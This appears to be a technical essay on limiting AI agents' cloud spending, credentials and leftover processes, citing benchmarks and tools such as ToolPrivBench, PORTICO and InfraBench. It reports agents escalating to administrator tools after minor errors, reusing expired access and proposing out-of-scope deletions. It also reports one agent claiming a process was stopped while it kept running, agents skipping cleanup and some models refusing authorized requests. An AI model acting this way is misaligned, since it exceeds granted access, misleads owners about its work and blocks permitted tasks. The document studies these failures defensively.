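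Prompt billing data helps only if someone notices the spending. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project using Claude, and that the spending went unnoticed for nearly five months. The bill appears to be for using the model rather than for machines, but spending on machines can go unnoticed in the same way. The average is around $500 an hour, nearly twice the DN42 rate. At that rate, a hobbyist would be in serious financial trouble within a day, while a company of Amazon's size can miss the expense among its other spending. An alert on the account's total would therefore have to be set very low to catch it. Separate alerts for each service, or better for each task, would make the expense easier to detect because each would cover much less ordinary spending.

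### What each bound stops, and when

Owners can bound an agent's compute at several points, from before it rents anything to after the charge appears.

| Bound | When it acts | What it can stop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review with a cost estimate | Before the request | A plan that is visibly too big | Charges that depend on use, and repeats of an approved plan |
| Approved size list | At the request | Large or expensive machine types | Any number of small machines |
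| Quota | At the request | Machines beyond a set total | Everything below the total, and services it doesn't count |
| Launch alert | Minutes after launch | Nothing until someone reacts | Spending until then |
| Budget alert | Up to a day after the spending | Nothing until someone reacts | A day's spending or more |
| Hard cap | When counted spending reaches the limit | All further spending, useful or not | Use that the meter has not yet counted |
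| Separate account | Throughout | Harm to other projects from the agent's mistakes or its limits | All spending inside the account |

**Plan review** is the only one of these that can catch a misunderstanding of the task. Tools can estimate the monthly cost of an infrastructure template before anyone deploys it. For the DN42 machines, the estimate would have been between $7,000 and $11,000 a month, and to approve it the operator would have had to believe that indexing a hobby network was worth that much. Reviewing one plan also takes less effort than approving a long run of commands, and as Anthropic's figures showed, users are far more willing to reject plans than commands.

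The accuracy of a cost estimate depends on its assumptions about running time and traffic. An hourly price alone doesn't show what the machines will cost if nobody shuts them down. Outgoing traffic and on-demand functions are even harder to price because their cost depends on what the agent does once everything is running. The approval should also limit the number of copies, or the agent can deploy an approved template repeatedly.

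**Size lists and quotas** work without anyone having to judge each request. On AWS, an organisation can set a rule across all its accounts that denies expensive machine types, and AWS will refuse a request for one whatever the agent's reasons. A quota limits the total number of virtual processors in use. The five DN42 machines had 240 between them, so a limit of 16 would have stopped the first one. An owner needs both controls, since a size list alone would let an agent start a hundred small machines at $0.40 an hour each, or $960 a day in total.

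Default quotas offer limited protection because cloud companies set them largely to protect their own capacity, and the defaults may be far above what a task needs. AWS also applies many quotas separately to each region, so an owner who limits machines in one region should also block the others.

These limits also restrict only the resources they list. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its keys and used them to run Claude models on Amazon's servers. A ban on large machines would not have prevented the charge, because the attackers never rented any. An agent acting in good faith could also run up charges on a service that the limits don't cover.

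The budget setting in an agent's harness can mislead. Claude Code can stop a session that has spent a chosen amount on the model, but the machines the session rents are billed by a different company and don't count towards that amount. The DN42 operator's proposal had a similar gap. They planned to start "a new small agent" with a restricted key and a limit of 100 megabits per second on scanning. The speed limit would have protected the other participants' connections, but an agent could still rent 30 machines without exceeding it.

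A **hard cap**, in the strict sense, means the provider stops the service at the limit and never charges the customer more. This is difficult for a provider whose billing data is hours behind, because it must either count usage much faster or pay for the overrun itself.

The large general-purpose clouds have mostly kept such caps for free or credit-funded accounts. As of 2025:

- Microsoft's Azure had a spending limit that disabled services once a subscription's included credit ran out. It did not offer this on ordinary pay-as-you-go subscriptions.
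- Google Cloud's budgets sent notices but did not stop usage. A customer could write a program that cut off billing for a project when a notice arrived, at the risk of losing data.
- AWS offered new customers a free plan that ended when their credit was gone. Paying customers could have AWS Budgets block new launches or stop machines automatically, but these actions relied on the same late data as the alerts.

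Providers change these terms, so an owner should check what applies to their type of account before trusting an agent with it. A low limit on a payment card is a poor substitute, because the customer still owes for the machines already used even if the bank declines the charge.

**A separate account** makes spending limits much easier to apply, though it doesn't limit spending by itself. InfoQ recommends one for each agent workload because the owner can then block large machines and unused models there without affecting other work. Unexpected charges are also easier to spot, since a $50 charge is more noticeable in an account that normally costs $3 than in a company's main account.

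For a task like the DN42 scan, a separate account with a low quota, limited to a short list of small machines, would have prevented nearly all the machine costs, even with a careless operator and a bad plan. For most experimental work, I would prioritize these restrictions over any dollar limit.

### When a cap stops work that should continue

The main objection to automatic limits is that they block necessary spending as well as waste. A cap that cuts everything off halfway through a database move may leave the data split between two systems. If an operations agent adds machines to serve the extra customers during a big sale, a cap that triggers then will take the shop offline, and the lost orders could cost far more than the machines.

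The spending figures can also be wrong. In July 2026, a pricing error in an AWS cost tool inflated the estimates that AWS emailed to customers. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) reports estimates of up to $2.5 trillion, including one of $2.5 billion for a user who had actually spent $0.19. Amazon said the estimates "do not reflect actual usage and charges" (quoted in Shanklin, 2026, *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike*). An automatic shutdown that relied on those estimates would have switched off that user's systems despite the low actual spending.

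This is a good argument against a switch that shuts down an entire production system when spending reaches a set amount. It is a much weaker argument against limits in general, because the owner can choose what happens at the limit. Blocking new machines while letting existing ones finish stops the growth without interrupting running work. The bill keeps rising, but at a rate the owner already knows. Limits on the number and size of machines don't depend on prices, so a billing error can't trigger them.

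The owner can also have the harness refuse a task at the start if the remaining budget won't cover it. For the load test, the harness multiplies three machines by two hours at $0.40 an hour, adds an allowance for traffic, and reserves the total from the task's budget. If there isn't enough left, the agent asks for more before starting anything. This works well for tasks of predictable length but badly for an operations agent handling a surge of customers, because nobody knows in advance how long the surge will last.

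For that agent, the owner needs a limit well above normal demand and a person who can raise it quickly. If the shop usually runs ten machines and needed 30 in its busiest hour last year, a limit of 40 leaves room for a better sale, while a deployment loop would hit it within a few repeats. A limit of 40 might still be too low, and the shop would then lose orders until someone raised it. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much an hour of lost sales costs compared with an hour of runaway machines, which the shop's owner can judge better than the agent.

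## Credentials: which keys the agent uses and how long it keeps them

Spending limits barely restrict an agent's credentials, because holding a key costs nothing. To judge whether an agent has more access than its task needs, an owner has to check what access it inherited when it started, what access it chose to use, and when that access ends. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might inherit an administrator's key and use it only to read one file, or it might choose a suitably narrow key that still works a year later.

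### What the agent inherits

An operating system controls access by user account. When an engineer starts a coding agent in a terminal, the agent and every command it starts run under the engineer's account. Those commands can read the files where cloud command-line programs keep their sign-in tokens. They also receive copies of any keys in the terminal's environment variables, the named settings that a terminal passes to the programs it starts. The agent therefore has access to these credentials without anyone granting it.

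Saltzer and Schroeder wanted programs to have no access by default until somebody grants it. But according to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), coding agents routinely inherit access to files, credentials and the network as soon as someone installs them.

An agent that inherits a user's access can usually do more than its task requires, because organisations set permissions by job role. An engineer who sometimes repairs a database still has permission to alter it when she asks an agent to read the logs, so the agent can alter it too.

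Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub. A user with 50 repositories connects an agent through an older type of token, which covers every repository the user can access. The agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, but the token allows roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. A newer type of token could restrict the agent to reading that one repository, but it would be too narrow for the agent's next task, repairing a build.

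To show that excess permissions are normal, the same paper cites two striking figures. Both predate the wide use of coding agents:

- **Identities use only 1% of their permissions.** This comes from a March 2023 blog post by Joy Chik of Microsoft, reporting the company's own study of cloud accounts. The post also announced new features in Microsoft's identity products, so Microsoft had a commercial interest in the finding. An unused permission isn't always unnecessary either, as the rollback key showed.
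- **99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had too much privilege.** This comes from a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues, *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example after each change to the code. Nearly all of them could write to the repository when reading would have been enough. GitHub gave workflows write access by default at the time, so the figure mostly shows how rarely people change a default.

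The two figures suggest that an agent that borrows an existing account or token will often inherit excess permissions that nobody removed for the previous user, but neither figure measures how much excess access agents hold.

The obvious remedy is to give the agent its own identity, with the role and narrower temporary credentials that AWS recommends. For example, the role might let the load-test agent read any storage in the test account, while the credentials for one call let it read only a single folder.

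Even a carefully chosen permission can be broader than the user's request. OAuth is the usual standard for letting one application act on a user's account in another. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that OAuth grants permission for a type of operation, such as making transfers, even when the user only asked the agent to send $100 to Bob.

Somebody also has to work out the narrow list of permissions for each task, and it would be convenient if an agent could do it. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 terminal tasks. Each model read the task, looked at the environment and wrote a policy stating which files the agent could read, change or run. The models often left out permissions the task required while granting others it never used, some of them to sensitive files. Making a model more cautious would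 therefore reduce the unnecessary permissions but not supply the missing ones.

Letting the models reason for longer didn't help. Each became more consistent in its own kind of mistake, either too broad or too narrow. Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then checked each entry for a reason to keep it. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for the models that had been too strict, and made attacks less successful against every model tested. An agent's draft is a useful starting point, but an owner who applies it unchecked should expect both failed tasks and unnecessary access.

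### Which authority the agent uses

An agent with several tools or keys still has to choose between them. Yang and colleagues, who devised the formal test for whether a smaller option is sufficient, measured these choices with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which is sufficient for the task. The ordinary tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection. A model fails a scenario if, within five turns, it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

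Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the scenarios. Two groups of scenarios are particularly relevant to an agent's footprint. The infrastructure group covers cloud services and running live systems, and the persistence group covers needlessly permanent changes.

| Model | All scenarios | Infrastructure | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 64.3% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56% | 51.8% | 44.0% |
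| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% | 53.6% | 52.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32% | 46.4% | 29.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% | 24.1% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 19.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 14.3% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5 | 9% | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 3% | 7.1% | 6.6% |

For MiniMax, Grok, Gemini and GLM-5, the first column averages the published category results, weighted by the number of scenarios in each category.

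Nine of the eleven models did worse on infrastructure than overall. Some of the differences are small, and there were only 56 infrastructure scenarios, so Claude's 7.1% failure rate amounts to four failures. GPT-5.2 and Claude each failed more often on persistence scenarios than on any of the other four types of risk. Models that mostly avoid administrator tools can still make a change permanent when it should have been temporary.

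Most of the failures followed an error. Of the 53 scenarios GPT-5.2 failed, it chose a powerful tool straight away in five, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that each error, even a dropped connection, makes the model less sure that ordinary tools can do the job. They also suggest that infrastructure work makes escalation look reasonable, because engineers sometimes need more powerful access to repair a broken system.

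This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it directly. An agent could also learn the wrong lesson from real systems. Suppose a database is unavailable for ten seconds, and the load-test agent gets an error with its read-only key. It then finds an administrator key in `.env` and tries that. By then the database is back and either key would work, but the agent has only seen the administrator key succeed, which looks like evidence that it needed the more powerful key.

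The percentages in the table aren't current rates for deployed agents. Yang and colleagues simulated the tools and scripted the errors, and AI companies have since released newer models.

### Showing agents how powerful each tool is

Agents might choose more powerful tools because nobody tells them how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this by running all the ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models. In some runs, they added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In others, they instructed the model to follow least privilege and, if a tool failed, to retry it or try others at the same privilege level before escalating. They also tested the labels and instruction together.

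The first call to each ordinary tool always failed and the second always succeeded, so a model never needed a powerful tool, even after every ordinary tool had failed once.

Labels reduced failures by the benchmark's measure on every model with much room to improve. On Qwen3.5-397B, for example, the rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But that measure stops counting once the model has tried all three ordinary tools, so a model can improve its score by trying each of them once and then escalating anyway. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article:

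- With no labels or instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful tool.
- With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors and switched to the same powerful tool.
- With labels and the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool twice, and the second attempt worked.

A better measure is how often the model finished the task without using any powerful tool. The results for the five larger models were:

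| Model | Neither | Labels only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The labels did little by themselves, except on Kimi. They worked much better on three of the models when combined with the instruction, presumably because a label only identifies the less powerful tool, while the instruction is to keep trying it. Part of the instruction's advantage may come from the benchmark's design, because the second attempt always works. The instruction would help much less during an hour-long outage.

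Claude scored low because it typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. The benchmark counts this as an unfinished task, but an owner might be quite happy with it, particularly if the alternative was for the agent to use an administrator key.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues also checked whether any extra text would have the same effect by labelling each tool with its typical response time. These labels didn't reduce failures on any model, and on DeepSeek they raised the failure rate from 18.6% to 30.7%, so the content of the privilege labels mattered. Replacing 30% of the cost scores with random numbers preserved most of the benefit on the two small models tested. A slightly wrong label may therefore still help, but the result also suggests that models will follow a misleading one,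 so the owner should supply the labels rather than whoever wrote the tool.

A related benchmark, *SudoBench* (2026), uses pairs of requests in which one is authorized and the other isn't. The two look identical unless the system shows the model information about authorization. Without that information, the models handled both requests correctly in 5.8% of pairs. In tests where an agent might use its own access on behalf of someone who lacked it, displaying the permission scopes raised the share from 4.9% to 51.8%, but the models still got at least one request wrong in almost half of the pairs. Some models refused authorized requests merely because they involved sensitive data, such as personnel records.

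Labels and instructions take little effort, and owners should use both. But neither prevents an agent from using a working key, so an agent shouldn't have a key whose misuse would be serious.

### Short-lived tokens

The simplest way to end an agent's access is to give it a token that expires. An issuer, a service that creates credentials, checks what the agent may do and returns a token that is valid for a set period. The service that receives the token rejects it after that period, so the agent doesn't have to give it back. GitHub, for example, can issue an application a token that expires after an hour and covers only named repositories and permissions.

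*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agents get a short-lived credential from a separate service for each operation. One reason is that agents produce a lot of text, and secrets can end up in their logs. A token that expires after 15 minutes is harmless if someone copies it from a log a month later.

The right period depends partly on what the token allows, and it makes sense for more dangerous permissions to expire sooner. Parkinson and colleagues propose dividing a fixed period by a weight that reflects how powerful the permission is. With their example period of 60 minutes and their weights of 1, 3 and 9, an agent could hold read access for 60 minutes, write access for 20 and administrative access for just under seven.

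Short expiry times achieve little if the agent also holds a permanent key that it can exchange for new tokens at any time. The agent's access then lasts as long as that key does, so the owner should keep the key in the harness or with the issuer. Revoking a token before it expires may not take effect immediately, because some services cache recent approvals for a while and requests already under way may finish.

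A fixed token lifetime can only approximate how long a task needs access. An agent that uses a one-hour token for a ten-minute repair keeps its access for 50 minutes after the work is done.

### PORTICO: ending access when a subtask ends

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that sits between a coding agent and its tools, checks every call, and ends access when the reason for it ends. The paper's main example is a task to add a timeout setting to one file, `src/api.py`, and carry the change through to a second file, `src/serialization.py`.

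1. Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract. It gives the agent access to the first file and its test, and says the agent may request the second file. It forbids the packaging notes and the network. It also lists the events that end a grant, such as the tests passing.
2. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO compares the request with the contract and ignores any argument the agent makes for it.
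3. PORTICO grants the request by adding handles to the agent's menu of tools. A handle is a reference that works only for one file, one kind of access and one grant.
4. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file, and PORTICO checks each call before running it.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO closes the grant. The handles disappear from the menu before the agent's next step, and PORTICO refuses any attempt to reuse them.

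Simplifying Santos-Grueiro's notation, PORTICO permits an action *a* if

*G(a) and P(a) and [I(a) or L(a)].*

*G(a)* means no general prohibition applies, and *P(a)* means the action fits the current phase of the task. *I(a)* means the contract allowed the action from the start, and *L(a)* means an open grant covers it. Closing the grant makes *L(a)* false, so the action fails even though the agent still remembers the name of the file.

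The agent can't close or extend a grant by announcing that it has finished. PORTICO accepts only events from sources it trusts, such as a test that PORTICO ran or a decision by an authenticated person. The agent needs a new trusted event to reopen a closed grant.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never revoked them. Both completed all ten runs and stayed within scope until closure. When the agent then tried to reuse the old access, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test of six attempts to write through an old handle, none succeeded under PORTICO and all six succeeded without revocation.

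This result shows that the mechanism works as designed. It does not show how often an agent would reuse old access unprompted, because the tests triggered the attempt. In the follow-up, for instance, a live model was told to reuse the handle.

PORTICO also made some tasks harder to finish. On a set of coding tasks that often required extra files, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. When agents couldn't request more access, the success rate was 21%, so most of the benefit of starting with narrow access depends on a good process for widening it. In further runs on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 with the version without revocation. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that closed grants too early or offered no trusted way to reopen them, and to models that didn't ask again.

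The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- **Every action goes through PORTICO.** This is difficult for an agent with a shell, which can get around limits on its other tools.
- **PORTICO correctly identifies what each call does.** A single shell command can read files, change them and contact the network. PORTICO refuses commands it can't classify unless someone explicitly approves them.
- **PORTICO processes closures before the agent's next action.** If several agents share a grant, it has to check the handle again immediately before each action takes effect.
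- **The contract is right.** If it allows the wrong file, PORTICO will too. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write.

The last assumption may take the most work to satisfy in practice, but there is good evidence that even a short written scope is worth having. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The agents' automatic permission checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions outside the intended scope. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it could delete, and the agent proposed deleting some that belonged to a colleague.

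The same omission explains most of the errors. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule against them appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools returned. When the researchers added a statement of which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, the checkers' approval rate for those 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the statement included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The researchers derived the statements from the benchmark's answers, so a hurried developer's version would probably work less well. Still, a single sentence such as "only delete test files that I own" is much easier to write than a full contract.

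### A long job whose token expires halfway

Short-lived access is easiest to justify when the task is short. For example, an agent might have to copy 1.2 million orders from a shop's old database to a new one. At 10,000 orders a minute, the job would take two hours, but the agent's token lasts only one. After an hour, the agent would have copied 600,000 orders, and the new database would reject the next batch.

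If the agent starts over with another one-hour token, it will fail again at the same point. If it continues from where it thinks it stopped, it may copy some orders twice. *Loop Engineering* (2026) lists such duplicates among the recurring failures of long-running agents. An idempotency token works here as it does for machines. The agent numbers its batches from 1 to 120, and the new database rejects any number it already has.

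The agent might also find the administrator key in `.env` and use it to finish the job. The ToolPrivBench results make this a realistic worry, since an expired token produces an error in the middle of a task. The harness can reduce the risk by telling the agent that the token has expired and how to renew it, instead of returning only "access denied".

A renewable lease limits write access to roughly the time the job needs. Shortly before the token expires, the harness checks that the copy is still progressing and, if it is, requests another token with the same permissions from the issuer. The harness revokes the token once both databases contain the same number of orders. An owner could avoid renewals by issuing a 24-hour token, but that would leave 22 hours of unnecessary write access if the job finished on time.

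Shorter leases limit the damage if the job crashes. When a crash comes after 70 minutes and nothing revokes the token, access lasts another 50 minutes with one-hour leases and five minutes with 15-minute leases. The shorter leases require eight tokens instead of two and make the job more dependent on the issuer. A 20-minute issuer failure would interrupt a job on 15-minute leases but might not affect one on one-hour leases. For a copy that can stop safely between batches, I would choose the shorter lease.

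Renewal shouldn't be automatic, because the authority behind the job may have changed. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that schedules an authorized data export before its manager loses access. The export should still run if the organisation had also given the agent permission directly, but not if the permission came only through the manager. The agent's permissions look the same in both cases until the manager loses access, so the issuer has to keep a record of who granted what to whom.

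Choi and colleagues also found that language models are bad at working this out for themselves. They tested four models on 16 pairs of such cases, where the two cases in each pair called for opposite answers. With only a short extract of the events, the models got both answers right in at most two pairs. When the system also supplied a trusted decision, they got both right in 15 or 16 pairs. The issuer should therefore look up the answer in its records when the copying job requests renewal, and give the agent only the result.

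If the issuer refuses, the agent should stop after the current batch, record the batch number and tell the developer that the copy is unfinished. This works because the job can stop safely between batches. If the new database must accept all the orders in one two-hour operation, the lease must cover those two hours plus some margin.

Many databases check a credential only when a program opens a connection, so an agent that connects in the first minute may also be able to keep copying long after its token expires. The developer might welcome this, since the job finishes without renewal, but the agent keeps its access for as long as the connection lasts. The harness therefore has to close the connection as well as revoke the token.

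## Background processes: what keeps running and who cleans it up

Revoking a token ends an agent's access to a service, but it doesn't stop the programs the agent started. A test server or a nightly job keeps running until it finishes, crashes or receives a stop signal. An agent's session may last only a few minutes, and after it ends, any stop signal has to come from a person who knows about the program or a system that tracks it.

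### How a process outlives its session

On Linux and macOS, every running program is a process, and almost every process has a parent, the process that started it. Suppose an agent starts a web server to check a page it has just edited:

1. The harness starts a shell to run the agent's command.
2. The shell starts the server.
3. The server starts four workers to handle requests.
4. The harness stops the shell and reports that the task is finished.
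5. The server has now lost its parent, so the operating system assigns it a new one, usually the first process on the machine, known as init.

Init adopts every process in this position. It collects the exit status when a process ends, but it has no record of why the server started or when it should stop. The server was linked to the agent by its parent process ID, which changed in step 5. The server and its workers now run until the computer restarts or somebody notices and stops them.

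The first sign of a leftover process is often a blocked network port. *RepoGenesis* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write complete web services, had to deal with this between tests because stopping only a service's main process often left its workers holding the port. The next test then failed with the error "Address already in use". An agent that gets this error in ordinary work can start its server on another port, and the page will load, but the computer will then be running two servers.

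A leftover process also keeps the credentials it started with. Li and colleagues found that under all three coding agents they tested, one process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including API keys. If a forgotten server started with a payment key, any program the developer runs later could therefore read that key.

Some programs should keep running after the window that started them closes. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness in which a daemon, a program that runs permanently in the background, owns every agent session, so the agent keeps working when the user closes the window. Each session has a stable identifier, which lets the user find it again, read its history and give it new instructions. The daemon still manages these sessions, so they aren't orphans.

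A cloud machine is tied to an account rather than a parent process. The account may last for years, and the cloud company charges it until someone deletes the machine. After the session that ordered the machine ends, the only record of its purpose may be a line in the agent's transcript. Restarting the developer's laptop ends orphaned processes but doesn't affect the cloud machine. A scheduled job can be even more persistent, because it starts new processes, and perhaps new machines, after someone has removed the old ones.

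### How much gets left behind

In *MemMux*, Muku (2026) measured what remains on a computer after someone stops a group of agents. Most tests replaced the agent with a simple program that held some memory and started one child process. Muku ran up to ten of these programs at once, stopped them in three ways and counted the processes still running ten seconds later.

Stopping only the ten root processes left all ten children running, using 303 MiB of memory in total. MemMux, Muku's own tool for managing agents, left none running. The same was true of tmux, a free program that developers have long used to keep several terminal sessions open. This is a good reason not to stop only the root process, but it doesn't show that anyone needs a special product to avoid leaving children running.

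Muku repeated the test with three real Claude Code agents and stopped them mid-task. Stopping only the root processes left three processes and 525 MiB behind. When the agents finished normally, every method cleaned up completely. The danger therefore seems greatest when something interrupts the work, such as a timeout, a crash or an impatient user.

An agent's own stop command may not work either. Li and colleagues connected three coding agents to the same model and had each one handle a background task five times. The results were the same in all five runs:

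- **Claude Code** reported that it had stopped the task and deleted it from its list, but the process kept running under init.
- **Codex CLI** stopped the task properly by sending the equivalent of Ctrl-C to its terminal.
- **Gemini CLI** could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Its task numbers referred to the shell that had launched each command, not to the command itself.

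These results apply to particular versions running without their interactive interface, and five runs can't establish how often a stop fails in daily use. Still, the Claude Code result is worrying because the agent had good reason to believe it had cleaned up. Claude Code's usual cleanup on exit might also miss the process, which is no longer on its list. After each stop, the harness should check the operating system's list of processes as well as its own.

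There is little evidence about how many leftover processes build up on ordinary computers. *Take back what your agents leave behind* (Fazioli, 2026) reports 28 leftover Codex processes holding 2.68 GB on one Mac, the oldest of which had been running for 32 hours. They came from small background programs with no idle timeout, and most of these programs served folders that no longer existed. Deleting a folder before the session ended had also deleted the information needed to shut its program down. Fazioli makes a tool that removes such processes, and the average can't be estimated from a single Mac.

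The largest count comes from a training system, and its agents were not at fault. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that creates pods for agents to practise in. A pod is a container or small group of containers that Kubernetes runs on a shared cluster of machines. In an early stress test, some pod requests timed out or were cancelled after Kubernetes had accepted them. The cancellation skipped the service's cleanup code, so the pod started with nothing waiting to use it, and a retry created another.

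Over the whole job, the service created 13,516 pods and deleted 7,612. The other 5,904 remained until Kubernetes cleared them at the end. Up to 1,723 of these could have been in legitimate use, so at least 4,181 (31% of all pods created) were excess near the end of the job. No agent chose to create or keep the excess pods. After repairs to the service, a short training run left none of its 1,281 pods behind.

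It is harder to measure whether agents clean up when the choice is theirs. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of model and harness three attempts at each of 12 infrastructure tasks. Separate checks covered whether the system worked, whether the repair would survive a restart and whether the agent had finished the cleanup.

| Type of check | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
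| Functional | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup, both tasks | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |
| Cleanup, Pelican task | 1 of 54 | 1.9% |
| Cleanup, Slurm task | 188 of 432 | 43.5% |

Only two of the 12 tasks had cleanup checks, and 89% of the observations came from the Slurm task. Giving the two tasks equal weight would lower the cleanup rate to about 23%. Neither the original rate nor the reweighted one is a reliable estimate of how often agents clean up in general.

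The checks measured leftover or outdated state rather than orphaned processes. In the Pelican task, agents had to repair a broken trust relationship between servers and close the incident. Many made the repair correctly but left a marker showing the incident as open. The Slurm checks tested for leftover packaging files and outdated limits in a job scheduler. The agents couldn't see the checks, so some may not have realised these things mattered.

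Gao and colleagues conclude that the agents tended to stop at the first visible sign of success. The same failure applies to background processes. After a load test, that sign is a finished report, which looks the same whether or not the three machines are still running.

### Stopping everything on one computer

A process group is a set of processes that share a group number, which lets the harness stop them all at once. The harness can use one as follows:

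1. It starts each of the agent's commands in a new group.
2. Any process the command starts joins the same group by default, and keeps the group number even if init adopts it.
3. When the task ends, the harness sends the whole group a request to terminate and waits a few seconds for programs to save their work.
4. It sends a kill signal, which programs can't ignore, to anything still running.
5. It checks that nothing from the group remains.

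RepoGenesis uses a group to stop each web service between tests. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes another benchmark that puts each agent run in a new group and, if time runs out, kills the whole group, including any shells and subagents.

Without a group, the harness has to find an agent's descendants by following parent process IDs. Muku notes that the harness must then stop the descendants while the root process is still alive, because the IDs that connect them disappear when the root exits.

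A process can leave its group, and server programs sometimes do so deliberately to keep running after the user logs out. When Yan and colleagues tested their cleanup code on eight cases involving child processes, only a child that had started its own session survived, and their service needed a separate check to find it. MemMux looks for such escapes by comparing the process list once a second. It found all ten that Muku planted, but would miss a process that escaped before the first comparison. Running the agent in its own container solves most of this problem, since removing the container stops everything inside it.

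The short wait in step 3 protects unfinished work. MemMux goes further by recording the state of an agent's uncommitted code before it forcibly stops the agent to free memory. Muku demonstrated this only once, and restoring the work still takes some effort. But saving first is the right order, because an afternoon's edits are worth more than half a gigabyte of free memory.

### Ending cloud resources whose creator has gone

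Process groups work only within one computer. After the session ends, something in the cloud has to determine when a cloud resource is no longer needed and shut it down.

Kubernetes can do this with an **owner reference**, a field on one object that names another object as its owner. Sandman sets the training job's own pod as the owner of every practice pod. When someone deletes the job's pod, Kubernetes also deletes everything that names it as owner. In one test, an orphan disappeared about 11 seconds after its owner.

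The choice of owner determines whether an owner reference helps. Closing a task can remove its load-test machines if they belong to a record of the task, but machines that belong to the developer's account last as long as the account does. An owner reference also removes nothing while the owner exists, which is how thousands of excess pods could pile up in Sandman before the job ended. It works only within one system, so Kubernetes can't detect that a session on somebody's laptop has crashed.

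A **lease**, like the one on the database-copying token, doesn't depend on anyone noticing a crash. For the load-test machines, it could work like this:

1. The harness creates the machines with a lease of 30 minutes.
2. Every ten minutes, it checks that the test is still making progress and, if so, extends the lease to 30 minutes from then.
3. If the harness crashes, the extensions stop.
4. A separate cleanup program, which runs every five minutes, deletes any machine whose lease has run out.

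After a crash, the machines can run for at most 35 minutes, which is the length of the lease plus the gap between cleanups. At $1.20 an hour, that costs $0.70, compared with $864 if nobody shuts them down for 30 days.

The harness has to check for progress because a frozen test's process is still running. Lease renewal also has to stop when the session ends. If the agent starts a background script to renew the lease, that script can become an orphan and keep the machines running indefinitely.

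Leases can end useful work by mistake. With these settings, the harness has two chances to renew before the lease runs out, so one failed request does no harm but a half-hour network fault stops the test. This is acceptable for a load test, which the developer can easily repeat. A production database shouldn't be on a lease that deletes it automatically.

Some sandbox services have a built-in lifetime, which has much the same effect without renewal. In a test of one such service, OpenSandbox, Yan and colleagues cancelled 215 requests, and 191 sandboxes kept running. They had set the lifetime to four hours. With the default of ten minutes, those sandboxes would have shut down much sooner.

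Ordinary cloud machines usually have no such lifetime, so the owner has to add an **expiry tag**, a label such as `delete-after: 2026-12-05T18:00`. A cleanup program has to read the tag and delete the resource, which requires its own credential with permission to delete. The harness should add the tag in the same request that creates the machine, because the agent may crash before it can add one later. The owner can also have the cloud company reject any request without a tag. As a backup, the agent can set each machine to switch itself off after three hours, although its disk may remain and continue to cost money.

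A **final teardown** is still worth doing because it removes everything as soon as the work ends, rather than when a lease runs out. It should delete scheduled jobs first, so that they can't create anything new, and then running programs, machines and data. The credential that permits the deletions must be deleted last.

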